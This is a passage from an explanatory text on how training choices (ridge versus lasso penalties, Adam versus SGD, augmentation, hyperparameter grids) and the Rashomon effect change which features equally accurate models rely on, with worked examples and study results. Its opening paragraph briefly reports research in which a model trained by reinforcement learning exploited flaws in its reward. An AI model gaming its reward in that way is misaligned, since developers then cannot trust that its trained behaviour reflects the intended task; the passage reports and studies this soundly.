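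These results make OpenAI's account plausible, since they show that a habit trained under one set of instructions can spread to others. But most of that gap remained after the intervention, so spreading is not automatic. Zhao and colleagues also taught the goblin habit with written examples, whereas OpenAI's models supposedly learned it from a reward. The one reinforcement-learning experiment by Zhao and colleagues involved a different behaviour, exploiting flaws in the reward, which reached 42–55% across the prompts tested. OpenAI's explanation is probably right about where the goblins started, but it is still unknown how much of their spread came directly from the reward and how much from recycled answers.

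## Testing what the learning algorithm contributes

The reward that probably started the goblins is only one part of a learning algorithm. Changing other parts, such as the penalty or the optimiser, can also change which features a model uses when trained on the same data. To measure the effect, the analyst uses the same procedure as for a change in the data, but keeps D fixed in f = A(D, seed) and changes one part of A.

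Testing the learning algorithm can show why the bank's model uses card limits rather than incomes, which changing the data did not. The bank's rule is a small decision tree. When the algorithm searches for the best question to split on, "is the limit at least 8,000?" and "is the income at least 32,000?" tie because they sort past borrowers into the same groups. Software breaks such ties by column order or at random. The bank could swap the two columns, or change the random seed, and train again. If the new tree uses income, the data did not favour the limit over income.

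Accuracy is a poor guide to which features a model uses. Shah and colleagues cite a comparison of ImageNet classifiers whose accuracy varied by less than 1% but whose shape bias varied a lot.

### Ridge and lasso on the same data

In the two-feature example, changing only the penalty changes which features the model uses. As before, Y = X₁ + ε, the features have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the data is unlimited. Ridge regression and the lasso minimise

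ridge: ½E(Y − β₁X₁ − β₂X₂)² + ½λ(β₁² + β₂²)

lasso: ½E(Y − β₁X₁ − β₂X₂)² + λ(|β₁| + |β₂|)

(The halves are a common convention for the lasso, and they don't affect ridge's solution.) Take λ = 0.1. For ridge, setting the derivatives to zero gives

1.1β₁ + 0.9β₂ = 1

0.9β₁ + 1.1β₂ = 0.9

Since 1.1² − 0.9² = 0.4, the solution is β₁ = (1.1 − 0.81)/0.4 = 0.725 and β₂ = (0.99 − 0.9)/0.4 = 0.225.

The lasso's penalty has no derivative at zero, so it is easier to start with a model without X₂ and check whether adding X₂ would help. With β₂ = 0, the condition for β₁ is −(1 − β₁) + 0.1 = 0, so β₁ = 0.9. The unexplained part of the outcome is 0.1X₁ + ε, which has a covariance of 0.09 with X₂. Adding a small positive weight on X₂ would therefore reduce the error term by 0.09 per unit of weight but increase the penalty by 0.1 per unit, so the best weight for X₂ is zero. This holds at any correlation ρ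 below 1, because the error term would fall by λρ per unit of weight while the penalty would rise by λ.

Ridge regression penalizes the square of each weight, so a small weight adds very little to the penalty. Every feature correlated with the remaining error therefore gets some weight. The lasso penalty rises by the same amount for each unit of weight, whichever feature receives it, so the lasso puts weight on the feature that reduces the error most per unit.

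| | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of X₁ and X₂ | 0.725 and 0.225 | 0.9 and 0 |
| Permutation importance of X₁ and X₂ | 1.16 and 0.11 | 1.80 and 0 |
| Expected loss, same correlation in use | 0.515 | 0.510 |
| Expected loss, no correlation in use | 0.626 | 0.510 |
| Expected loss, X₁ scrambled in use | 1.67 | 2.31 |

On test data like the training data, ridge and the lasso have nearly the same loss. If the correlation disappears, ridge does worse because it relied on X₂. But if a fault scrambles the records of X₁, ridge does better because X₂ still carries some of the lost information. So neither penalty is safer in general. The lasso kept the right feature here because the data was unlimited. In a small sample, X₂ can happen to track the outcome more closely than X₁, and the lasso may then keep X₂.

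Ridge's results also depend on the features' units. Suppose the bank fits a linear model to incomes and card limits, where each limit is exactly a quarter of the income. Ridge gives each feature a share of the combined effect in proportion to the square of its scale. With both amounts in the same currency unit, income gets 16/17 of the effect, or 94%. If the bank records incomes in thousands, the limits become numerically 250 times as large as the incomes, and nearly all of the effect goes to the limit, even though the two features are still equally informative. Analysts usually avoid this by rescaling all features to the same variance, which makes ridge split the effect equally here. A decision tree wouldn't need the rescaling, because it uses only the order of a feature's values.

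### Predictivity and availability

Nobody can rescale the features of a photograph in this way, because the network receives only pixels. Hermann and colleagues therefore distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data in which they could set the two separately:

1. Draw a label y, either +1 or −1.
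2. Draw two hidden values, a shortcut z_s and a core feature z_c, from normal distributions with means yμ_s and yμ_c, variance 1 and covariance 0.6.
3. Multiply each value by its own amplification, α_s or α_c, and by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The sum of the two is the input x.

The model is given only x and y. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, which depends only on μ. Its availability depends on α, just as the availability of income as a feature depends on its units. The experiments also varied availability by passing a feature through random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input, so that a network would have to undo this transformation to use the feature.

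To see what a trained model relied on, they tested it on a 30 × 30 grid of pairs (z_s, z_c). If the predictions ŷ are coded as +1 and −1,

reliance = |average of ŷ × sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ × sign(z_c)|

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the best possible classifier

A model that follows only the shortcut has a reliance of 1, and one that follows only the core feature has a reliance of −1. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 85% and the core feature 90%, even the best classifier gives the shortcut about two fifths as much weight as the core feature.

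When both features had a predictivity of 90%, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the other feature. One of the networks shown had a shortcut bias of 0.53.

They then kept the dataset fixed and changed the network. When the shortcut had 85% predictivity and 64 times the amplification of the other feature, deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias. In another test, where both features had 90% predictivity and the shortcut had 32 times the amplification, networks with nonlinear units were more biased than linear ones, which were relatively unbiased. A single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, was enough to produce a bias.

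The same thing happened with images of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features. The size of each shape controlled how available its feature was. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, relied on the larger shape's colour even when it was the less reliable clue. This may be why networks often use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

On the Waterbirds dataset, the background affected the network's answers much more than it would affect those of the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing its colour each raised accuracy on images where the background did not match the bird.

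Those last changes were to the data, which shows that availability depends on the input as well as the model that processes it. In the miniature experiment with stars and moons, for example, location was available to a fully connected network but not to a convolutional one. An analyst who finds a shortcut can make it less available either by editing the images or by choosing another architecture.

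### Why nonlinear networks favour available features

Hermann and colleagues explain the bias with the neural tangent kernel, a function k(x, z) that describes how a training step on example z changes the network's output for example x. In a very wide network, this function stays nearly constant during training, so training behaves like a much simpler method called kernel regression. The network's output is a combination of patterns called the kernel's eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue, and gradient descent learns the patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

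They consider networks with one hidden layer and assume that the examples of each class lie close together. They then slightly change how much each feature is amplified in the formula for the learned function and measure how quickly the function's shape changes. A network is biased towards availability if it is more sensitive to the more available feature.

Linear networks show no such bias, but the setup nearly guarantees this result. Their kernel has only one eigenfunction here, so the change can only multiply the whole output by a constant, which doesn't affect the measure. Scale can still affect other linear models, as it does in ridge regression on incomes and card limits.

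The ReLU kernel, after they approximate it with a simpler formula, has two eigenfunctions. The difference in sensitivity between the features then has the same sign as

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a is amplification and μ increases with predictivity. If the features are equally predictive, the network is always more sensitive to the more available one. If one has a predictivity of 85% and the other 90%, their μ values are 1.04 and 1.28, so the less predictive feature wins once its amplification is 24% higher. But this gives only the direction of the bias. The two sensitivities are equal up to the eighth derivative and first differ at the ninth, so the theorem can't show that the bias is large enough to matter. The evidence for that comes from the experiments.

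Lim and colleagues drop the assumption that examples lie close together, which they argue is unrealistic for real images. For the clustered data described earlier, they derive how fast a linear network learns each cluster's feature. The remaining error on a feature shrinks in proportion to e^(−eigenvalue × time). The feature's eigenvalue is s + πm², which is also the denominator in their formula for its weight, and it grows with π, the cluster's share of the data.

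If the variance within each cluster is s = 0.1 and each cluster's centre is at a distance of m = 1 from zero, a cluster with half of the data has an eigenvalue of 0.6, and one with a tenth has an eigenvalue of 0.2. When the error on the larger cluster's feature has fallen to 5% of its starting value, the error on the smaller cluster's feature is still at 37%. Most examples in a biased dataset contain the shortcut, so the network learns it first.

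Earlier work mainly attributed the shortcut's continued influence after training to max-margin bias, the tendency of gradient descent to leave as wide a gap as possible between the classes. Lim and colleagues prove that a shortcut can still dominate when a penalty controls this margin. They also examined which parts of an image affected each eigenfunction of a small ReLU network. The eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues were affected mainly by an artificial patch in images of digits and by the background in Waterbirds.

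Lim and colleagues find that linear networks learn shortcuts, while Hermann and colleagues find them unbiased. These findings are compatible because Hermann and colleagues measure excess reliance, which is zero for a model that matches the best predictor. The weights Lim and colleagues describe are those of the best linear predictor for the training data, so most of the shortcut effect would count as the data's contribution under Hermann and colleagues' definition. An analyst measuring the algorithm's contribution has to subtract this part first.

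### Adam and stochastic gradient descent

The optimiser can matter even when the network, the data and the loss stay the same. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient g of the loss on a small batch of examples and changes each parameter in proportion to it. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also keeps running averages of the gradient, m, and of its square, v:

SGD: change in parameter = −η × g

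Adam: change in parameter = −η × m/√v

Here η is the learning rate. Suppose the gradient stays at 1 for the weight on an easy feature and at 0.1 for the weight on a harder one. SGD changes the first weight ten times as fast. With Adam, m/√v is 1 for both weights, so they change at the same speed.

Networks trained with SGD tend to learn simple functions of their inputs, a tendency called simplicity bias. Harshay Shah and others (2020) found that such networks relied on a simple feature even when a more complex one was equally or slightly more predictive. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether networks trained with Adam have the same bias.

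They first studied a problem with two useful coordinates. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. The horizontal coordinate nearly separates the classes by itself, but the best boundary bends around the left cluster and so needs both coordinates. They proved that with gradient descent, all the network's hidden units end up responding only to the horizontal coordinate, which gives a straight boundary. With a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, some units respond to both coordinates and the boundary bends.

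The proof assumes unlimited data, a simplified loss and a fixed output layer. In experiments with 5,000 training examples and a standard loss, the boundaries looked much like those in the theory. The network trained with Adam was only 0.32 percentage points more accurate than the other, so ordinary test data would hardly have revealed that the two networks used different features.

Differences are much larger in tests where the simple feature misleads. In one, the networks had to tell images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2. In training, a small patch in the corner was red for 0 and green for the others, and the test swapped the colours. The network trained with Adam scored 86%, and the one trained with SGD scored 66.6%. A network that used only the patch would have scored 0%, so both had learned something about the digits. A linear model, used as a check on simplicity, agreed with the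 SGD network on 95.5% of test images and with the Adam network on 84%.

They also used MNIST-CIFAR, whose images combine a digit with a car or truck, as in the last-layer experiments. In training, the vehicle always matched the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time.

| Worst-group accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit replaced by black | 1.7% | 20.6% |
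| After retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Adam's advantage is large, but 14.2% is still far below the 50% that guessing would give. Both networks mostly followed the digit when it disagreed with the vehicle. The last row shows that both had learned a good deal about vehicles, the Adam network more than the SGD network, but made little use of it. A developer with this problem would gain much more from retraining the last layer than from switching from SGD to Adam.

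Adam also had better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. Vasudeva and colleagues don't claim that Adam is always better, and they note that a preference for simple features can help on data that resembles the training data.

Models trained with Adam do not generally spread their reliance over more features. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) studies training after the loss is already small, when many parameter settings fit about equally well. When the labels contain random errors, SGD drifts towards settings that minimise the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, while Adam minimises the sum of their square roots.

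The consequences are easiest to see in a diagonal linear network, a linear model in which each coefficient β is the difference of two squared parameters. There, SGD in effect minimises the sum of |β|, like the lasso, and Adam minimises the sum of √|β|. Suppose two identical features share a total weight of 1. If one feature has all the weight, both sums are 1. If the weight is split equally, SGD's sum is still 1 but Adam's is 1.41, so Adam favours using one feature. Ridge regression minimises the sum of squares, which is only 0.5 for the equal split, so it favours using both. In the paper's experiments, Adam needed less data than SGD to find the few features that mattered. It had no advantage in deep matrix factorisation, where a good solution has a simple structure across the whole matrix rather than a few large entries.

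So Adam led models to use more features in one setting and fewer in the other. The results are compatible because they concern different models and different stages of training, but they rule out the claim that Adam always leads models to use more features, or always fewer.

### When an optimiser's advantage persists

In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (October 2026), Zhang and Liu tested how far such advantages depend on the rest of the training set-up. They trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial tasks and compared Adam, SGD with momentum, and Muon, a newer optimiser that changes a whole weight matrix at once, by about the same amount in every direction.

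In one task, the label was the product of two hidden signs. Each example followed one of three patterns, which determined the two signs that mattered. The rarest pattern made up 10% of the data, and most of the 3,124 inputs were irrelevant. Muon was about 12 percentage points better than SGD on the rarest pattern, but only about one point better overall.

They then froze the weights on the random background inputs at their initial values. The background still entered the network, but training could no longer change how the network used it. The rule and the share of rare examples stayed the same, yet all three optimisers improved greatly on the rarest pattern and Muon's lead disappeared.

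| Accuracy | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest pattern, all weights trained | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Rarest pattern, background weights frozen | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |
| Hardest cases of a second task, all weights trained | 50.2% | 50.4% | 49.9% |
| Hardest cases of a second task, weights on irrelevant inputs frozen | 70.6% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Product of ten signs | 84.8% | 78.1% | 75.0% |

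The second task combined rules of different difficulty with thousands of irrelevant inputs. Zhang and Liu tried 20 optimiser configurations, and all of them stayed at chance on the hardest cases. Freezing the weights on the irrelevant inputs raised accuracy by 18 to 20 points. Setting those inputs to zero only at test time did not help, so the harm had occurred during training.

A likely explanation is that the networks used the irrelevant inputs to memorise the training examples. With thousands of random inputs and only 8,192 examples, some inputs will match the labels by chance. But freezing also cut the number of trainable parameters in the second task from 800,514 to 21,250, and Zhang and Liu accept that they would need a control with equally few trainable parameters to show that the location of the frozen weights matters. The remedy also has limits, since in a third task the networks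 still performed near chance on the hardest cases even when every irrelevant input was removed.

Their results also complicate the finding that Adam resists shortcuts. The task with rare patterns included a misleading cue that matched the label about 65% of the time in training. When the cue disagreed with the label at test time, Adam was 72.3% accurate and SGD was 81.7% accurate. In another task, the label was the majority of 17 weak signals, and a single stronger cue matched the label 90% of the time in training. Adam and SGD had nearly equal overall accuracy, and Muon relied most on the cue. Reversing the cue changed 74% of Muon's predictions in this task and 7% in the task with rare patterns.

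The last row of the table comes from a task with no misleading cues. The label is the product of several signs, and no smaller set of those signs gives any information about it. This rule is complex by any standard, and SGD learned it better than Adam did. With 13 or more signs, all three optimisers were close to chance, though the inputs still contained enough information for an accuracy above 90%.

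These comparisons depend heavily on tuning. For the product of ten signs, trying lower learning rates raised SGD's validation accuracy from 81.5% to 85.4%, a gain more than half as large as its final test lead over Adam. Muon did best at the lowest rate tried, so an even lower one might have improved its score. An analyst who compares optimisers should therefore tune each one separately and report the range of learning rates tried. Using the same rate for SGD and Adam would not be a fair control, because a good rate for SGD is usually a bad one for Adam. Most of the results also come from three seeds.

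If the validation data used for tuning contains the same shortcut as the training data, choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy can favour models that use the shortcut. The selection rule is then part of the learning algorithm's contribution to which features the model uses.

### Finding differences nobody suspected

All of these experiments started with a feature that someone already had in mind. ModelDiff, by Shah and colleagues, avoids this by comparing the datamodels of two learning algorithms, on the assumption that algorithms that use different features will also depend on different training examples. For a photograph of a cat in an unusual pose, a model that uses texture should depend on training photographs with similar fur, while one that uses shape should depend on photographs with a similar pose.

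The method has seven steps:

1. For every test example, compute one datamodel for each algorithm on the same training data. Each datamodel is a list of weights θ, one for each training example. Divide each list by its length as a vector, so that only its direction matters.
2. Remove from the first algorithm's list whatever it shares with the second's: residual = θ¹ − (θ¹ · θ²)θ².
3. Run principal component analysis on the residuals of all test examples. This finds the directions in which the residuals vary most. Each direction is a weighted combination of training examples that the first algorithm may use and the second may not.
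4. Check each direction by measuring how much of the variation in each algorithm's datamodels it explains. It should explain a lot for the first algorithm and little for the second.
5. Collect the test examples whose residuals line up best with the direction. These form a subpopulation.
6. Look at the subpopulation, guess which feature its members share, and design a change to the input that adds this feature.
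7. Apply the change to test images and compare its average effect on models from the two algorithms.

Suppose the training set has only two photographs, one of a spider on a web and one of a spider on a leaf. For a test photograph of another spider on a web, the first algorithm's datamodel is (0.8, 0.6) and the second's is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.6, so the residual is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0), which gives weight only to the training photograph with the web. If many test photographs have a similar residual, principal component analysis will find this direction, and a person who looks at those test photographs may notice the webs.

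The analyst swaps the two algorithms' roles to compare the second with the first. Shah and colleagues did this in three case studies, each changing one part of training. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in the model's confidence in the named class.

| Part of training | Change to the image | Class | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Spider web over the whole image, 30% opacity | Spider | +11 with augmentation, +1 without |
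| Augmentation | Yellow polka dots, 30% opacity | Salamander | +14 with, +2 without |
| Pre-training on ImageNet | Yellow square | Landbird | −4 with pre-training, +12 without |
| Pre-training on ImageNet | Human face in the background | Landbird | +4 with, −1 without |
| Noise in SGD | Two high-contrast rectangles | Truck | +7 with low noise, +2 with high noise |
| Noise in SGD | Black-and-white patch | Dog | +14 with low noise, +9 with high noise |

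(For the spider web, the paper also reports an effect of 15 points in its introduction and 13 in a caption, without an exact opacity for either. The figure of 11 is the one it ties to 30% opacity. Stronger overlays widened the gap between the algorithms.)

The augmentation consisted of random crops and horizontal flips, which most developers use routinely. It raised average accuracy from 81% to 89% but also made the models rely more on webs. A plausible reason is that random crops sometimes remove the spider and leave the web in an image still labeled "spider". *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) similarly found that methods meant to remove shortcuts often reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on others.

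Pre-training had mixed effects as well. It removed the models' reliance on yellow but introduced some reliance on human faces, which appear in the background of some of the photographs but are otherwise unrelated to land birds. In the third case, a larger learning rate and smaller batches made SGD noisier. The models trained with less noise relied more on simple patterns such as rectangles, which looked roughly like the cab and cargo area of a truck.

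Steps 1 to 5 produce a group of images, in which people can see almost any pattern. The last step makes the results convincing because it tests the guessed feature directly, by adding it to other images and measuring the effect. This doesn't prove that the feature was the reason the group stood out, and the method can miss a difference if nobody recognises what the images have in common. Shah and colleagues show that an image-and-text model can help people recognise it. For the two Waterbirds groups, the model suggested captions such as "yellow" and "canary" for one and "florist" and "faces" for the other.

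The algorithms in the case studies also differed in accuracy, which weakens the comparison. The Waterbirds models had an average accuracy of 89.1% with pre-training and only 63.9% without it. A model that has learned little about birds may respond to a yellow square because it has learned no more useful features, so part of the difference may come from how well the models had learned the task. Training the better models for less time, until the accuracies match, would test this.

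ModelDiff can find differences that a comparison of predictions would miss. When Shah and colleagues restricted the analysis to test examples on which both algorithms gave the same answer, they found directions similar to those from the full analysis, which showed that the models were relying on different training examples to reach the same answers.

### Cheaper and later methods

ModelDiff takes a lot of computation because its datamodels require training many models, though Shah and colleagues got similar results with a tenth as many. Park and colleagues replaced the datamodels in the first step with scores from TRAK, their faster attribution method, and found the spider webs again with 100 times less computation. This makes ModelDiff practical for image classifiers of moderate size, but a person or another model still has to interpret the groups.

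Other methods search for inputs that reveal how models behave, rather than comparing how the models use their training data. *DiG-IN* (2024) uses an image generator to look for images that expose a classifier's errors or make two classifiers disagree. For language models, Google DeepMind built "diffing agents", which write their own prompts to look for differences in behaviour between models and then check what they find. A fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences, as it did with the Gemma model that assumed its users were women, but an agent can follow up on a hint of a difference by writing more prompts.

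These methods don't need the training data, which suits an auditor. But they compare two trained models, which may differ only because of their random seeds. To attribute a difference to the algorithm, the analyst would have to find the same difference in several pairs of models trained with different seeds.

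## Comparing equally accurate models that rely on different features

Different learning algorithms, or the same algorithm run with different random seeds, can produce models that are about equally accurate but rely on different features. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. An explanation of a single model may therefore not generalize, because another model that predicts just as well might have a different explanation.

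### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

A Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose expected loss is within a margin m of a reference model, usually the best in the class. Model class reliance, which Fisher and colleagues introduced, is the range of reliance on a feature within that set:

model class reliance on j = [lowest reliance on j, highest reliance on j]

In the bank's home region, a rule based on card limits and the matching rule based on income make identical decisions. Both belong to the Rashomon set even if the margin is zero, so the range for each feature includes zero.

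The range is harder to calculate in the two-feature example, where Y = X₁ + ε and the features have correlation 0.9. The best model, X₁, has a loss of 0.5 and permutation importances of 2 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. An alternative model is 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂.

- Loss: the error is 0.5(X₁ − X₂) + ε. The difference X₁ − X₂ has variance 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, so the loss is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.55, only 0.05 above the best.
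- Shuffling X₁: the error becomes X₁ − 0.5X₂ − 0.5X₁′ + ε. The part X₁ − 0.5X₂ has variance 1 + 0.25 − 0.9 = 0.35, so the loss is 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.1. The rise is 0.55.
- Shuffling X₂: the error becomes 0.5X₁ − 0.5X₂′ + ε, with a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1. The rise is 0.45.

The same steps for any linear model β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ give

permutation importance of X₁ = 2β₁(1 − 0.9β₂)

permutation importance of X₂ = 1.8β₂(1 − β₁)

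With a margin of 0.05, reliance on X₁ ranges from 0.55 to 4.35 and reliance on X₂ from −0.02 to 0.45. (A negative score means that shuffling the feature slightly improves the predictions.)

| Model | Loss above the best | Importance of X₁ | Importance of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂ | 0.05 | 4.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.9X₂ | 0.19 | 0 | 1.62 |

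The model at the upper end for X₁ gives X₂ a negative weight, which mostly cancels the extra weight on X₁ in real data because the two features move together. Shuffling removes this cancellation, so much of the score of 4.35 comes from unrealistic inputs. Ridge regression and the lasso would not produce this model, because with unlimited data neither gives X₂ a negative weight. Ridge models within the margin have a reliance on X₁ between 0.78 and 2. The range therefore depends on whether it covers every model in the class or only those that a training procedure would produce.

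The range of reliance also depends on the margin, which the analyst has to choose. A common choice is 5% of the best loss, which is 0.025 here and gives a range of 0.88 to 3.57 for X₁. At a margin of 0.19, the model 0.9X₂ enters the set and the lowest reliance on X₁ falls to zero. The margin at which this happens is, by definition, the LOCO score of X₁.

### Recidivism and race

Fisher and colleagues used model class reliance to examine how variables associated with bias, such as race, influence predictions of whether defendants will reoffend. Having more than three prior offences was one of the features that mattered in their analysis. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, also found this feature influential in the COMPAS data on reoffending.

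Unlike a single model's score, a range for race can show whether accurate models need race and how heavily they can rely on it. If the range includes zero, some model predicts about as well without relying on race, so a developer can't defend using race as necessary for accuracy. If the upper end is low, no model in the class can rely heavily on race and stay within the margin. The same limit applies even to a secret commercial model if it belongs to the class and is accurate enough, though outsiders may find these conditions hard to confirm.

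But a low range for race doesn't show that the predictions are fair. Shuffling race doesn't change each person's prior offences, and a model can use these as a proxy for race. The range also can't show whether the records are biased, for example because the police arrest some groups more often for the same conduct. And unless the range is narrow, we can learn little from it about how much the model a court uses relies on race.

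### Clouds, distributions and shared rankings

Separate ranges for each feature don't show how reliance on one feature varies with reliance on another. In the two-feature example, the ranges alone would allow a model with a reliance of 0.55 on X₁ and 0 on X₂, but the set contains no such model. In 2020, Dong and Rudin proposed variable importance clouds to show which combinations exist. A cloud represents each model in the set as a point whose coordinates are the model's reliance on each feature. The bank's cloud would include models that don't rely on income and models that don't rely on card limits, but no model that relies on neither. This would keep an auditor who saw two LOCO scores of zero from concluding that neither feature mattered.

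A cloud from one dataset doesn't show how much would change with a new sample. The Rashomon importance distribution, which Jon Donnelly and others proposed in 2023, adds this uncertainty:

1. Draw a new dataset by sampling the original examples with replacement.
2. Find the Rashomon set for this dataset.
3. Compute the feature's importance in every model in the set, and record the share of models below each possible value.
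4. Repeat for many datasets and average these shares.

The result is a distribution that gives, for example, the probability that a feature's importance is above some threshold. It is more stable than a single model's score. However, counting every model equally is somewhat arbitrary. If a class contains a thousand nearly identical trees that use income and ten that use card limits, income will dominate the distribution, although the data may not favour it.

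Laberge and others keep only the comparisons on which every model in the set agrees, instead of averaging. In the two-feature example, every model within a margin of 0.05 relies more on X₁ than on X₂. At a margin of 0.06 this is no longer true, so the method would leave the two features unranked.

These summaries don't account for unrecorded features. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) show this in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* with credit data from FICO. When the share of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance was the only feature, its range was clearly above zero. As they added other features, the range came to include zero. The range for an external estimate of the borrower's risk stayed above zero throughout.

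They deal with missing features by enlarging the Rashomon set. Fixing the missing features at particular values would make the true relationship a function of the recorded features alone, and each choice of values gives one such function. If the model class contains all these functions and none has a loss above some bound on the recorded data, they all belong to the Rashomon set with that bound as its threshold. The range of a feature's importance across this larger set can then include the importance it would have if nothing were missing. However, the analyst has to supply the bound, which depends on a belief about unseen data that the recorded data cannot confirm.

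### Sets that cross model classes

Algorithms that find Rashomon sets exist for only a few model classes, such as small decision trees and some additive models. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) describes a way to collect these sets for linear and logistic models that use only a few features. Most developers, however, try several model classes before choosing a model.

*CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) treats the model class as one more setting to search over, as in combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation (CASH). The CASHomon set contains every model, of any class tried, whose loss is within a margin of the lowest found. To avoid training every candidate, the algorithm predicts how well untried settings will perform, then trains the candidates that most reduce its uncertainty about the lowest loss and about which settings fall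 within the margin.

The search covered nine datasets, with a margin of 5%. On a version of the COMPAS data with only yes-or-no features, it found 338 models within the margin, including 178 boosted tree models, 66 neural networks and at least a few of every other kind. By contrast, all 346 models for bike rentals were boosted trees, and all 20 for a dataset of car ratings were neural networks.

Ewald and colleagues then compared permutation importance in the CASHomon set for COMPAS with permutation importance in a Rashomon set containing only small decision trees. They scaled the scores so that each model's most important feature had a score of 1. For one feature based on the number of prior offences, most of the small trees had scores near 0 or near 1, while a large share of the models in the CASHomon set had scores between 0.25 and 0.6. This is probably because a small tree has only a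 few splits, so it uses one of several overlapping features, while other models can rely on several of them. Someone who examined only the trees would have concluded that the feature is either very important or unimportant.

Some of the disagreement may come from weaker models, because the trees only had to come close to the best tree, which was often less accurate than the best model of another class. On one small dataset, some trees in the Rashomon set predicted worse than a constant guess, while a neural network made no errors. An analyst should check that the models in a Rashomon set predict well, since even the best model in a class can be inaccurate.

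The CASHomon set contains only models that training produces under some setting, so it can show a narrower range than the full classes would, like the ridge models in the two-feature example.

### How a grid of settings selects the genes

Even within one model class, the choice of settings can affect which features a model relies on. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) studied logistic regression models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. Researchers often publish the most important genes from such models as a panel for further study. Bensmail trained 10,000 models, one for each combination of 100 ridge penalty strengths and 100 random splits of the data. Their average accuracy was 98.4%.

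Strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points in accuracy, but they relied on different genes. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes of the strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 splits and never among the top 50 of the weakly penalised ones. CCK was among the top 50 of the strongly penalised models in 2 splits and of the weakly penalised ones in 87.

Bensmail then simulated researchers following a common procedure. Each took ten splits, tried a grid of ten penalties on each split, averaged the genes' contributions over the resulting 100 models, and reported the top 50 genes. On average, 41 of the 50 reported genes were also in the top 50 of the single most similar model, and the centre of the grid largely determined which model was most similar (a rank correlation of 0.92 over 350 simulated researchers). When the grid was centred on strong penalties, 12 genes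 typical of weakly penalised models appeared in none of the 50 simulated reports. When it was centred on weak penalties, HMGCS2 and six other genes typical of strongly penalised models were missing instead. The models from the two grids differed by 0.06 percentage points in mean accuracy.

After removing 25 genes that both kinds of model favoured, Bensmail compared the ten highest-ranked genes from each grid. On average, the lists had only 2.4 genes in common, a difference that could change which experiments a laboratory runs.

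The averaged panels also combined genes in ways the models did not. In 43 of 50 simulations, the panel covered the typical genes of both strongly and weakly penalised models better than any of the 100 models used to produce it. Nobody had tested the accuracy of a model that used this combination. Keeping only genes that were in the top 50 of at least 70% of the models solved this problem, because a single model then contained every gene in the panel. But the panel shrank to 24 genes and lost all 11 that were specific to the most strongly penalised models.

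"Same accuracy" is a slight exaggeration. The gap was only 0.21 percentage points, but the models misclassified only about 1.6% of samples, so it amounts to about 13% of their errors. The strongly penalised models were also more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits. Bensmail counts models as equally accurate if they are within one percentage point, which is a loose standard when the error rate is so low. The comparison of the two grids is more convincing because the gap there was much smaller. The simulation also averaged signed contributions, so a gene's contributions could cancel out if it pushed some models towards "tumour" and others towards "normal". Many researchers average absolute values instead, which the experiment didn't test.

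### How many models are enough

With ten yes-or-no features and trees up to four levels deep, a Rashomon set may contain more than a trillion trees. Arslan and colleagues built an algorithm that lists the trees from best to worst, so an analyst can stop at any point and still have the best ones. They then tested how early an analyst could stop without changing the ranking of features.

Their measure is close to LOCO. They removed a feature, found the best trees without it, and measured how much the losses rose across the whole list of trees. They did this on 29 datasets, each resampled 20 times, and compared the feature rankings from the best tree and from the best 100 trees with those from the best 10,000.

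| Agreement with the ranking from 10,000 trees | Best tree only | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Top five features (overlap of at least 0.8) | 19 of 29 datasets | 26 of 29 |
| Full ranking (rank correlation of at least 0.7) | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. Two top-five lists that differ by one feature score only 0.67, so a threshold of 0.8 is strict. A hundred trees seem to be enough to identify the top few features on most datasets, but they are often not enough for the full ranking, and a single tree is rarely enough.

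This helps analysts who want a typical ranking, but it doesn't apply to model class reliance, which is a range set by the most extreme models in the set. Adding trees can widen that range but never narrow it. For example, the best 100 trees could all rely on a feature while the next 10,000 include one that doesn't use it.

### Report the range, average the scores or explain an ensemble

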